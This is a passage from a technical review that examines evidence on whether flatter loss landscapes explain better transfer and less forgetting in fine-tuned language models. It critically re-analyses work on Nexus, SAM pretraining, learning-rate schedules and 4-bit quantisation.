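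Model size is another possible confounder. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the Fisher trace per weight in nine released models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Models with a lower trace per weight did better on four commercial tasks (rank correlation −0.90), but they also tended to have more weights (correlation −0.95). Once they controlled for size, the correlation with performance shrank to about −0.15. Liu and colleagues put their models into a common architecture, which makes the traces comparable but doesn't rule out that larger models have better features for some reason unrelated to flatness.

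The adversarial comparison avoids the problem of size, but its objective directly damages the features that the probe needs. The higher trace may be a side effect of that damage. A more convincing experiment would raise or lower the trace without targeting any task, keep the loss fixed, and measure whether transfer changed. The SAM run comes closest, but its loss wasn't quite the same.

The artificial tasks are also unusually close to pretraining. For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the task sentences come from the same distribution as the pretraining text. Liu and colleagues chose this to control for other factors, and largely left the effect of a change in distribution to future work.

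### Later evidence

Several studies on natural text have found that models trained on the same data perform similarly if their losses are similar. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to relate the loss on general text to the loss on the correct answers of nine benchmarks. Changing the pretraining data shifted the relationship substantially. Changing the model's size, the optimiser's settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to a very different design, had little or no effect. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of all sizes that used different ways of stretching a limited dataset fell on a single curve of downstream results against validation loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it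 to judge model designs by their pretraining loss.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that downstream performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they analysed, and that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

The work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues doesn't really conflict with the founding study. They tested models without any further training, where two models with the same predictions must get the same results. A difference in features would appear only with a probe or after fine-tuning, and there the pretraining loss does seem to be a less reliable guide. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), two versions of a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model did noticeably better after fine-tuning than a version with weaker weight decay, even though their pretraining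 losses were higher (2.621 and 2.706, compared with 2.609). As with the models of Yano and colleagues, pretraining loss clearly doesn't fully determine how well these models transfer, but this alone doesn't show that flatness is the missing factor.

The closest re-test of the trace itself is *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026). Sagawa and Kojima trained masked language models on molecules written as strings of symbols, using an architecture similar to Liu and colleagues' and the same batch size. They followed a model with 4.9 million weights through four passes over 42 billion tokens. The trace fell almost steadily, but performance after fine-tuning levelled off early, and probe performance tended to get worse. Across 36 tasks of predicting molecular properties, the correlation between the trace and fine-tuned performance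 was negative for some tasks and positive for others.

The pretraining loss fell along with the trace, so this wasn't a test at equal loss. That arguably makes the result stronger evidence against the flatness account, since a lower loss should also have helped transfer. The result at least shows that the pattern Liu and colleagues saw in longer training doesn't hold for every kind of data. However, the models were small, and predicting a molecule's properties may need features that have little to do with predicting its missing symbols.

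O'Neill and colleagues tested whether flatter models do better at nearly equal loss, but they used fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the four commercial tasks with many learning rates and batch sizes, producing 224 models. Among models that shared a base, a task and a fine-tuning method, those with lower validation loss reliably did better. The trace predicted performance less reliably, and in one of the four groups flatter models tended to do worse. Among pairs with losses within 0.01 of each other, the flatter model scored higher in 57 to 77 per cent of pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure represents 17 of 22 pairs, but different pairs can include the same model, so this is weaker evidence than 22 independent trials.

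As O'Neill and colleagues point out, this doesn't directly test the original claim, because all the models in a group started from the same pretrained weights and were tested on the task they had been fine-tuned on. Flatness was a better predictor when they changed the optimiser and measured a different outcome. On all four tasks, fine-tuning with Muon led to a flatter region than fine-tuning with AdamW, and to higher scores on IFEval, a general test of instruction following. Across these eight models, the rank correlation with the IFEval score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for the loss. But the IFEval score here measures how much general ability survives fine-tuning, which is closer to forgetting than to transfer.

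A direct experiment on natural text would pretrain models in different ways to the same loss and measure their flatness. The nearest example is Nexus, the optimiser that improved mathematics scores at nearly equal pretraining loss. Chen and colleagues found that it also lowered the top eigenvalue, but they designed it to bring the weights closer to the tasks' minimisers, so flatness and distance to the minimisers changed together.

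## How much is due to flatness and how much to distance from the task's minimum?

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, textbooks, mathematics and code. Each source has its own loss, and pretraining minimises the average. The weights it reaches may be close to a minimum of every source's loss, or far from all of these minima. Chen and colleagues point out that the pretraining loss can be the same in both cases, because weights far from several deep minima can have the same average loss as weights close to several shallower ones. They expect weights close to the minima to do better on new tasks, and they designed the optimiser Nexus to find such weights.

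In the second-order expansion, downstream loss can fall because the task's minimum loss is lower, because the minimiser is closer to the pretrained parameters, or because the loss curves less between them. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter distance. They found a downstream gain at nearly equal pretraining loss, but the distances they measured differ too little to account for most of it.

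### Why clustered minimisers should help

Their basic theorem assumes that each source k of K has the loss c + ½a‖w − wₖ‖², with the same minimum loss c and the same curvature a in every direction for all sources. The minimisers wₖ are drawn independently from one distribution, and their mean squared distance from its centre is σ². Because the curvatures are equal, the sources' gradients cancel at the average of the minimisers, so pretraining ends there.

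The average of the K minimisers is a little closer to them than the true centre is, because it depends on where they happen to lie. Its mean squared distance from them is (1 − 1/K)σ². Now take a new task from the same distribution. Its minimiser is at a mean squared distance of σ² from the centre, and the average of the K minimisers misses the centre by a mean square of σ²/K, so together they make (1 + 1/K)σ². The expected losses are therefore

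pretraining loss = c + ½a(1 − 1/K)σ²,

downstream loss = c + ½a(1 + 1/K)σ²,

and the difference between them is aσ²/K.

If two models have the same pretraining loss, the one with the smaller aσ² should do better on the new task. Halving either the curvature a or the spread σ² halves the gap, so the theorem supports flatness as much as closeness. It becomes an argument for closeness in particular only because Chen and colleagues hold the curvature fixed.

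The gap also shrinks as the number of sources grows. With a = 4 and σ² = 0.25, it is 0.5 for two sources and 0.02 for fifty. Chen and colleagues say that pretraining typically uses more than fifty sources.

The result also depends on the new task coming from the same distribution as the sources. Suppose instead that its minimiser lies at a fixed distance D from the centre. If the pretraining loss is P, the task's expected loss is

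P + ½a[D² − (1 − 2/K)σ²].

With more than two sources, clustering them now raises the downstream loss, because the floor must rise to keep the pretraining loss the same. So clustering helps such a task only if it also brings the task's own minimiser closer.

A second theorem lets the curvature along the relevant lines vary between λ_min and λ_max. The bound in the revised proof is still proportional to σ²/K, but it grows roughly as the fourth power of λ_max/λ_min. For curvatures between 0.1 and 4, as in the two-weight bowl, the bound is about 300,000 times λ_max σ²/K, which is far too large to be useful.

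### From distance to gradient similarity

Nobody can search for every source's minimiser at each training step, so Chen and colleagues work with gradients, which training computes anyway. Let gₖ be the gradient of source k's loss at the pretrained weights, and dₖ the distance to that source's nearest minimiser. The gradient is zero at the minimiser, and curvature builds it up along the way. If the curvature along the line is at least λ, then ‖gₖ‖ is at least λdₖ. At a minimiser of the pretraining loss, the gradients of the sources add up to zero, and squaring this sum gives

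Σₖ ‖gₖ‖² = −Σ_{i≠j} gᵢ·gⱼ.

Combining the two facts gives

(1/K) Σₖ dₖ² ≤ −(1/(Kλ²)) Σ_{i≠j} gᵢ·gⱼ.

So for a given λ, the less the gradients oppose one another, the closer the minimisers must be.

But the curvature λ may change too. If two sources have curvature 4 and minimisers 0.5 to either side of the pretrained weights, their gradients at those weights are 2 and −2, and the product is −4. Moving the minimisers to within 0.05 changes the gradients to 0.2 and −0.2 and the product to −0.04. Keeping the minimisers at 0.5 and lowering the curvature to 0.4 has the same effect. So when gradients oppose each other less, the minimisers may be closer or the landscape may be flatter.

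Chen and colleagues use the cosine similarity, which is the product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. They don't use the product itself because an optimiser can raise it just by making the gradients longer. When they tried it, the pretraining loss fell much more slowly than with AdamW. But at an exact minimiser, the cosine similarity is a poor guide to distance. In the example, it is −1 however close the two minimisers are, as long as they don't coincide. If K equally long gradients add up to zero, their average pairwise similarity is always −1/(K − 1).

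During training the gradients don't add up to zero, so they can share a direction and have a positive similarity. Nexus raises this similarity, and Chen and colleagues report its average over the run. The bound on distance applies only at the end of training. A higher average similarity during training may well correlate with closer minimisers, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### How Nexus works

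In ordinary training with several mini-batches per step, the optimiser adds up their gradients, all computed at the same weights, and then updates the weights. Nexus makes a temporary copy of the weights and moves the copy a little after each mini-batch, so it computes each gradient at a slightly different point. After the last mini-batch, it passes the copy's total displacement to an outer optimiser such as AdamW, which treats it as a gradient and updates the original weights. The next step starts with a new copy of the updated weights.

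Two mini-batches are enough to show why this rewards similar gradients. Suppose the copy takes a step of size γ along the first gradient, g₁. The second gradient is then about g₂ − γH₂g₁ instead of g₂, where H₂ is the Hessian of the second mini-batch's loss. If the order is reversed, the correction is −γH₁g₂. Averaged over the two orders, the sum of the gradients is

g₁ + g₂ − ½γ(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂).

The expression in brackets is the gradient of g₁·g₂ with respect to the weights. Nexus therefore performs gradient descent on the sum of the two losses minus ½γ times g₁·g₂, without computing a second derivative.

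Nexus also gives every step of the copy the same length γ, which replaces the product with the cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to terms of order γ³, the expected update combines the normalised gradients, a push towards higher similarity and a leftover term. They argue that the leftover term vanishes when the gradients line up with eigenvectors of the Hessian. In an experiment, the similarity rose steadily as the push grew stronger relative to the loss gradient, so the mechanism seems to work as intended.

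Nexus needs no extra gradient computations, and it lengthened training by only 0.55 per cent for a model with 1 billion weights and 2.52 per cent for one with 3 billion. Chen and colleagues set γ to the largest value that didn't noticeably slow the fall of the pretraining loss.

The theory is about sources, but the practical version of Nexus compares mini-batches. Chen and colleagues expect consecutive mini-batches to come mostly from different sources. If each mini-batch instead mixes several sources, Nexus mainly rewards agreement between random samples of the same mixture.

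Normalisation also gives every mini-batch the same weight, which favours text with small gradients and so changes the effective data mix. Chen and colleagues tested whether normalisation alone could explain the benefit by passing AdamW the normalised gradient of the whole batch, and found no improvement. But this leaves the relative weights of the mini-batches unchanged. A closer control would compute all the mini-batch gradients at the same model parameters, normalise each one, and add them.

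### The gain at nearly equal pretraining loss

Chen and colleagues trained models with AdamW alone and with AdamW plus Nexus, using the same settings. They tested the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each cell below gives the AdamW result first and the Nexus result second.

| Run | Pretraining loss | Mean downstream loss | Mean accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
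|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1.826 / 1.826 | 1.786 / 1.758 | 21.9 / 23.6 | 18 / 20 |
| 3 billion weights | 1.606 / 1.602 | 1.633 / 1.601 | 37.1 / 40.3 | 44 / 59 |
| 3 billion, twice the text | 1.591 / 1.588 | 1.623 / 1.593 | 38.0 / 41.7 | 54 / 62 |
| 3 billion, cosine schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 1.572 / 1.541 | 41.0 / 43.4 | 60 / 59 |

The small difference in pretraining loss can't explain Nexus's gain on downstream tasks. Doubling the amount of text lowered AdamW's pretraining loss by 0.015 and its mean downstream loss by 0.010. Nexus lowered the mean downstream loss by 0.032, while pretraining loss differed by only 0.004.

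The accuracies are less consistent than the losses. In the main comparison of the larger models, Nexus raised accuracy from 32 to 40 per cent on the mathematics test MATH and from 43 to 47 on the programming test HumanEval, but lowered it from 32.8 to 29.6 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared with the cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually instead of keeping it constant until a final decay. Yet Nexus reduced the loss on GSM8K by 0.043 with that schedule, more than the 0.032 in the main comparison. Switching to the cosine schedule raised AdamW's GSM8K score by 16 points. The GSM8K scores are all whole percentages, while the scores on the knowledge test MMLU are not, which suggests that Chen and colleagues used only about 100 GSM8K questions. The losses are therefore better evidence than the 15-point gain.

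Repeated runs support the finding that Nexus lowers downstream loss. Over two runs of the 3-billion-weight model, the mean downstream loss was 1.631 for AdamW and 1.609 for Nexus, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 for each. The difference of 0.022 is about a third smaller than in the main comparison. All the repeats used the same data order, so they don't test how much the results depend on data order.

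Chen and colleagues also report that the gain in mean accuracy grows with model size, from 0.8 points for the smallest of five models to 3.2 points for the largest. They take this as a sign that larger networks have more freedom to satisfy an implicit bias without giving up pretraining loss. But the smallest models score close to chance on the multiple-choice tests, so improving them may not raise their scores. In the repeated runs, mean downstream loss improved by 0.030 for the model with 1 billion weights and by 0.022 for the one with 3 billion, so the gain didn't grow with size.

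The gain depended on the data mix. When mathematics made up 10 per cent of the text, Nexus helped most with mathematics. When it made up 70 per cent, AdamW scored 77 on GSM8K and Nexus 76, but Nexus raised the MMLU score from 44.0 to 49.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar gradients let progress on common text carry over to rare text. Changes in the effective data mix could also produce a similar pattern. On a separate in-house corpus that they use to measure out-of-distribution loss, Nexus's loss was 0.012 lower than AdamW's with 10 per cent mathematics but 0.010 higher with 70 per cent.

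Most of these experiments use in-house text, so they are hard to replicate exactly. Chen and colleagues also tried public datasets but trust them less because they contain questions from the benchmarks.

### Can the distances account for the gain?

Chen and colleagues measured how far each 3-billion-weight model was from the point reached by further training on each task's data, which they used in place of the task's minimiser. If only the distance had changed, the quadratic term would have fallen in proportion to the squared distance. The quadratic term can't be larger than the task's whole loss, because the rest of the loss, the floor, can't be negative. The change in distance could therefore explain a fall in loss of at most AdamW's loss multiplied by the relative fall in squared distance.

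| Data | Distance (AdamW / Nexus) | Fall in squared distance | Most that distance could explain | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution text | 2.812 / 2.806 | 0.43% | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.500 / 4.482 | 0.80% | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| GSM8K | 3.418 / 3.326 | 5.3% | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| MATH500 | 3.775 / 3.766 | 0.48% | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| HumanEval | 4.472 / 4.444 | 1.25% | 0.014 | 0.030 |

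For HumanEval, the distance could explain at most 0.014 of the 0.030 fall. It could explain at most about half of the fall for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and for the out-of-distribution text, and less than a fifth for MATH500. These limits are generous because they assume the floor is zero. The table omits MBPP, a second programming test, because its distance rose slightly, from 3.645 to 3.648, while its loss hardly changed.

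GSM8K is the exception, because its distance fell by enough to explain the whole gain if the quadratic term made up at least 48 per cent of AdamW's loss on the task. But GSM8K is also the only task measured whose gradient became less similar to the pretraining gradient (the average similarity fell from 0.0374 to 0.0325). On GPQA Diamond, the similarity rose by 12 per cent but the distance fell by only 0.4 per cent. So gradient similarity doesn't seem to be a reliable substitute for distance.

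It is also slightly unclear whether the reported distances are squared. Chen and colleagues use "closeness" for the squared distance in their expansion, but describe these measurements as distances. If the figures are already squared, every limit in the table roughly halves. The limit for GSM8K would be 0.034, barely enough to explain the gain even with a floor of zero.

The theorem about clustered sources gives an even smaller number. With fifty sources and a pretraining loss of 1.606, aσ² can be at most about 3.3, because the floor can't be negative, so the gap between the downstream and pretraining losses is at most 0.066. Nexus reduced the measured distance for the pretraining data from 1.452 to 1.441, which cuts the squared distance by 1.5 per cent and would narrow the gap by about 0.001. The measured distances also conflict with the assumption that downstream tasks and sources come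 from the same distribution, since the distances to the benchmarks' minimisers are two to three times 1.452.

This depends on how close those endpoints are to the nearest minimisers. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. With their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 billion weights, a full first step covers a distance of about 1.1. The distances in the table are only a few times as long as that step, and most of the differences between AdamW and Nexus are less than a thirtieth of its length. The nearest minimisers might be much closer than the endpoints, and the two models might differ more in their distance from them. Distance could therefore matter more than the table suggests, but these measurements don't show that it does.

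### A path-based explanation

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation that involves neither distance nor curvature. If training follows the pretraining gradient in very small steps, the downstream loss changes at a rate that depends on how well its gradient lines up with the pretraining gradient. For each small fall in the pretraining loss, the downstream loss falls by that amount times

(g_D · g_P) / ‖g_P‖²,

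where g_D and g_P are the gradients of the downstream and pretraining losses. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the final downstream loss. If the pretraining loss falls by 9 in total, this ratio has to be only 0.0036 higher on average to lower the downstream loss by an extra 0.032.

This gives a more direct reason why similar gradients might help, since progress on the pretraining text then carries over to the task during training. But AdamW doesn't follow the gradient in this way, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio also depends on the lengths of the gradients, not just their similarity. On GSM8K the similarity fell while the loss improved, so the explanation would hold only if the task's gradient became longer relative to the pretraining gradient.

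### Did Nexus also make the landscape flatter?

Chen and colleagues say they left flatness out of their theory because earlier work had studied it at length and because they wanted to isolate the effect of distance. They therefore assumed that bringing the minimisers closer raises only the floor and leaves the curvature unchanged, and they state that this matches their experiments. As evidence they cite gradient similarities, distances, losses and a plot of the landscape, but they give no figures for the curvature or the floor.

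Chen and colleagues did measure curvature in an appendix they added in a later revision. Throughout the pretraining of the 1-billion-weight model, the top eigenvalue and the averages of the top 4 and top 16 eigenvalues were lower with Nexus than with AdamW. At step 50,000, the top eigenvalue was 8.330 with AdamW and 1.609 with Nexus. They conclude that Nexus affects both closeness and flatness, and that the contribution of each is still unknown.

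There are two reasons to expect the lower curvature. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper expands the Nexus update by one more order and shows a push towards lower directional sharpness along the sources' gradients. The theory of gradient noise also suggests a link between gradient similarity and curvature. Two mini-batches from the same mixture have different gradients because of noise, and near the lowest attainable loss the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian. If the gradients become more similar without the part they share getting longer, the noise must have decreased, and so must the trace of the Hessian.

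Results with smaller batches point the same way. Chen and colleagues trained AdamW with batches of 128 instead of 256. Late in training, its downstream loss was between those of ordinary AdamW and Nexus at equal pretraining loss. According to the theory of gradient noise, smaller batches push training more strongly towards flat regions, so flatness may explain this part of the gain. But Chen and colleagues don't report the curvature of these models, and the smaller batches raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final pretraining loss by about 0.02.

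A fivefold fall in the top eigenvalue may barely change the quadratic term, because that term depends on the curvature along the line to the task's minimiser. The average curvature along that line is 2(loss − floor)/d², so for AdamW on HumanEval it is at most 2 × 1.116/4.472², or about 0.11. This is far below the top eigenvalue of 8.3, although the two figures come from models of different sizes and from different losses. The line evidently runs mostly along directions much flatter than the steepest one, and the curvature in those directions could stay the same while the top eigenvalue falls.

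A model with 3 billion weights can probably memorise the answers to a few hundred questions, so the floors may be close to zero. If they are exactly zero for both models, the formula implies that Nexus lowered the average curvature along the line by 1.5 per cent for HumanEval and 2.2 per cent for MATH500, and raised it by 2.9 per cent for GSM8K. Changes this small would be enough to explain the gains, which are only about 3 per cent of the loss. Slightly lower floors could also produce the same gains.

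Chen and colleagues could settle this much from their existing runs, because the loss at each endpoint estimates the floor, and the average curvature then follows from the formula. Finding out what causes the gain would still require changing the curvature and the distance separately. In concurrent work, Watts and colleagues pretrain for flatness directly.

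## Does pretraining for flatness give a better model after fine-tuning?

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights, some with a standard recipe and some with recipes meant to reach flatter regions of the loss landscape, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. At the same level of performance on the new task, the models pretrained for flatness kept more of their general ability. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights and got better scores after fine-tuning when they left learning-rate decay out of pretraining. Because the experimenters chose the recipes, the recipes caused the differences unless those differences are due to chance. It is harder to say whether flatness caused them, because each recipe also changes other things.

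### The learning–forgetting frontier

At a higher learning rate, a model usually learns more about the task during fine-tuning but also forgets more of its pretraining. A single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence about the pretrained model, which may look good only because the learning rate suited it. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each model at dozens of learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². For each result, they measured the loss on held-out task examples and on held-out pretraining text. The learning–forgetting frontier is the set of results that no other result from the same pretrained model beats on both losses.

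Suppose a task's minimiser is one unit from the pretrained weights, the task loss has curvature 1 along the line between them, and fine-tuning covers a distance s along that line. The excess loss on the task is then ½(1 − s)², and the forgetting is ½ks², where k is the curvature of the pretraining loss. At s = 0.5, the excess loss is 0.125 for any k. The forgetting is 0.125 if k is 1 but only 0.025 if k is 0.2, so the flatter model forgets 80 per cent less at the same fine-tuning loss. If forgetting is instead capped at 0.025 for both models, fine-tuning the sharper one has to stop at s = 0.22, where the excess loss is 0.30.

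But both models have the same task loss before fine-tuning, and both reach the same minimum if fine-tuning runs to convergence. So a better frontier doesn't mean the flatter model can learn the task better when forgetting doesn't matter.

Trying many learning rates also removes part of the problem with units. If we could multiply all the weights by ten without changing the function, the model would look a hundred times flatter. But AdamW without weight decay, which Watts and colleagues used for fine-tuning, would follow the same path at ten times the learning rate, so the frontier would not change. Rescaling different layers by different amounts could still change it.

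### Pretraining with SAM

Watts and colleagues pretrained on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or SAM on top of AdamW. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW alone and reused it for SAM, which if anything favours AdamW. The fine-tuning sets were StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions and answers) and MusicPile (text about music).

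Pretraining with SAM gave a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pretraining loss than AdamW on all five fine-tuning datasets. The largest reported effect was for a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder. At equal fine-tuning loss, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW, which correspond to cuts of 10 and 39 per cent in the typical probability the model gives to the actual next word. The gains were smallest on Tülu-3, probably because its text is closest to the pretraining text.

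SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew as pretraining went from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, because the AdamW models became easier to damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* had already reported this effect of long pretraining, so SAM might help only because it trains more slowly. Its pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or slightly worse, so a SAM model might behave like an AdamW model stopped earlier.

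To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss. They chose a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach, and for each model they recorded the lowest pretraining loss among the fine-tuned versions that reached it. The SAM models consistently forgot less. Once the AdamW models with 60 million weights reached a pretraining loss of about 3.43, further pretraining still improved the base models but made the versions fine-tuned on StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA worse at general text. With SAM, further pretraining kept improving the fine-tuned models over the whole range tested. This is good evidence against the idea that SAM only delays training. Such comparisons at equal loss are rare for natural text, although this one measures forgetting and not transfer.

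### Higher learning rates and shorter decay

Changing the learning rate, unlike using SAM, adds no computation. A model with 60 million weights, trained with AdamW on 192 billion tokens, reached its lowest pretraining loss at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The frontier on StarCoder kept improving up to 3 × 10⁻³, the highest rate that Watts and colleagues tried, even though the higher rates gave a worse pretraining loss.

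They also varied the length of the final decay, in which the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak. Decaying over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5 per cent, the shortest they tried, gave the best frontier. So developers who choose either setting by pretraining loss alone would get a worse starting point for fine-tuning, at least for models of this size.

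Using SAM only during the decay phase, the last 10 per cent of training, also improved the frontier and recovered much of the benefit of using SAM throughout. This suggests that the end of pretraining strongly affects how much a model later forgets.

### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, so quantisation changes almost every weight slightly. The direction of this change isn't particularly related to any task, whereas fine-tuning may move the weights more in steep directions. The trace of the Hessian should therefore predict damage from quantisation better than damage from fine-tuning.

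For the model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, quantisation raised the pretraining loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At the highest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay also reduced the rise. SAM may also produce fewer unusually large weights, which would help because the largest weight in a group commonly sets the spacing of the group's 16 values. But Watts and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on the largest weight, so this is probably not the main reason for SAM's advantage.

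Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, found a much smaller benefit. They continued pretraining two released models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, for about 0.4 billion tokens with several variants of SAM, then quantised them to 4 bits with a different method. For Pythia-70M, quantisation raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 11.12 per cent after training with AdamW and by 10.46 or 10.39 per cent after training with two forms of SAM. The better form reduced the increase in loss by about 6 per cent. For GPT-2 small, adding SAM to AdamW made no difference. The training was very short, so these results don't contradict the larger effects, but they suggest that using SAM briefly isn't always enough.

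### A model with 1 billion weights

Watts and colleagues then trained OLMo-2-1B with SAM for the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining, and gave a copy the same training with AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 over ten benchmarks and the SAM model 42.9. They fine-tuned both models at 20 learning rates, chose runs with equal fine-tuning loss, and measured forgetting as the drop in the benchmark average. They measured both drops from the AdamW model's 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW.

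The SAM model forgot 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22 per cent less on StackMathQA and 35 per cent less on Tülu-3. Watts and colleagues say in one place that it was more robust on all four fine-tuning sets, but their conclusion says that forgetting didn't improve on MusicPile. The lack of improvement is surprising because MusicPile was one of the two sets on which the small models gained most from SAM. The percentages depend on the fine-tuning loss at which one compares the models.

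The benchmark average is also an imperfect measure of forgetting, because fine-tuning on MetaMath can raise the score on GSM8K, one of the ten benchmarks. MetaMath consists largely of rewritten questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

Quantisation to 4 bits lowered the average score to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model, so SAM made the drop 40 per cent smaller. Most of this benefit comes from GSM8K, on which the quantised AdamW model scored 21.6 and the quantised SAM model 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks together, SAM made the drop only 17 per cent smaller, so it would be unwise to expect the same benefit for abilities in general. Small changes to the weights may show up first on GSM8K because a long calculation fails if any one step is wrong.

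### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 350 billion and 500 billion tokens, using seven learning-rate schedules for each size. One schedule kept the rate constant after warm-up. The other six lowered it either to zero or to a tenth of its peak, and did so linearly, along a cosine curve, or only in the last quarter of training. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the Tülu-3 instruction data.

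The constant schedule gave the worst pretraining loss at both sizes, 0.071 and 0.127 above the best schedule with decay, but it had the best average score after fine-tuning, by 0.3 and 1.1 points. The average covers MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval (in which a language model judges how well they follow instructions).

| Model | Schedule | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average |
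|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Constant | 84.0 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion weights | Best with decay | 83.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion weights | Constant | 79.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion weights | Best with decay | 78.4 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 53.9 |

A difference of 0.3 points between single pretraining runs means little by itself. Yano and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose the fine-tuning learning rates, so one of the three scores isn't independent of that choice. The judge compared each model's answers with those of a reference model, a lightly fine-tuned version of the constant-rate model. The reference and the choice of learning rates were the same for all schedules, so it isn't obvious which schedule they would favour.

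The result is more convincing because the constant schedule had the highest average in all six comparisons. When Yano and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, the constant schedule led by 0.7 points. In other experiments, they added mid-training, a further stage on selected high-quality text, and averaged seven tests after fine-tuning. Keeping the learning rate constant through both stages led to an advantage of 0.8 points for the smaller model, 1.1 for the larger one, and 1.4 for the smaller one after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

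GSM8K again accounts for much of this. The clearest comparison is between two 8-billion-weight models that were pretrained identically at a constant learning rate and differed only in whether the rate decayed during mid-training. Before fine-tuning, the model with decay scored slightly higher on GSM8K, by 53.9 to 52.8. After fine-tuning at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model with decay scored 34.5 and the one without scored 54.7. Part of the drop in its score may come from the test format, which gave the models eight worked examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards. The constant-rate model also scored higher on DROP, a reading comprehension test, by 36.4 to 32.6, but the model with decay was ahead by 0.5 points on the average of the six tests other than GSM8K.

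The larger model without decay did much better than its counterpart with decay on one test and about as well on the rest. The smaller model without decay matched or beat its counterpart on all seven tests, but never by more than 1.9 points.

### Seven points and one correlation

Yano and colleagues found that decay left the 1-billion-weight model two to three times as sharp, measured by the trace, on both pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. They report a correlation of −0.709 across schedules between the trace on pretraining text and the average score after fine-tuning.

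The correlation is based on only seven models, one for each schedule. If they were independent draws from a larger population, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.95 to +0.1, which includes zero. The constant schedule has a much lower trace than the others and the highest score, and one such outlier can produce much of a correlation. Among the six schedules with decay, the scores differ by only about one point. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

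The correlation therefore adds little to the direct comparison. It fits the idea that flatter models fine-tune better, but it would look much the same if leaving out decay helped for some other reason and also kept the model flat. A better test would be to check whether trace correlates with score among models with the same schedule.

### Better learning or less forgetting?

On their project page, Watts and colleagues argue that models that forget less end up learning more, because a new task relies partly on knowledge from pretraining. This is plausible for tasks such as mathematics or question answering. However, their main figures compare forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss. They show that models pretrained with a flatter recipe lose less ability when they learn a new task equally well, but not that these models can reach a lower fine-tuning loss.

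Yano and colleagues measured scores after fine-tuning, which reflect both how well a model learns the new task and how much it retains from pretraining. For the models pretrained on 350 billion and 500 billion tokens without mid-training, the constant schedule's gains came from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. Its score on MMLU, which depends most on knowledge from pretraining, was slightly lower than that of the best schedule with decay. This looks more like better learning than better retention. After 2 trillion tokens, however, the constant schedule was ahead on all three tests. With mid-training, the larger model's gain looks more like better retention, because the constant-rate version kept much more of its mathematics but scored 64.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 68.6 for the version with decay in mid-training. Leaving out decay may help with learning in some settings and with retention in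 others, but these scores are too few and too mixed to tell.

One could separate the two effects by reporting the lowest fine-tuning loss that each pretrained model reaches at any learning rate and the number of examples it needs to reach that loss, since neither depends on how much the model forgets.

### What else the recipes change

Models pretrained with a constant learning rate and with decay differ in more than flatness. While the rate is high, the weights keep bouncing between the walls of the loss valley, which raises the loss. Yano and colleagues lowered the rate to zero during fine-tuning, so the constant-rate model got its decay phase while learning the task. Part of its higher pretraining loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it is less surprising that this model fine-tunes better, and the explanation need not involve curvature.

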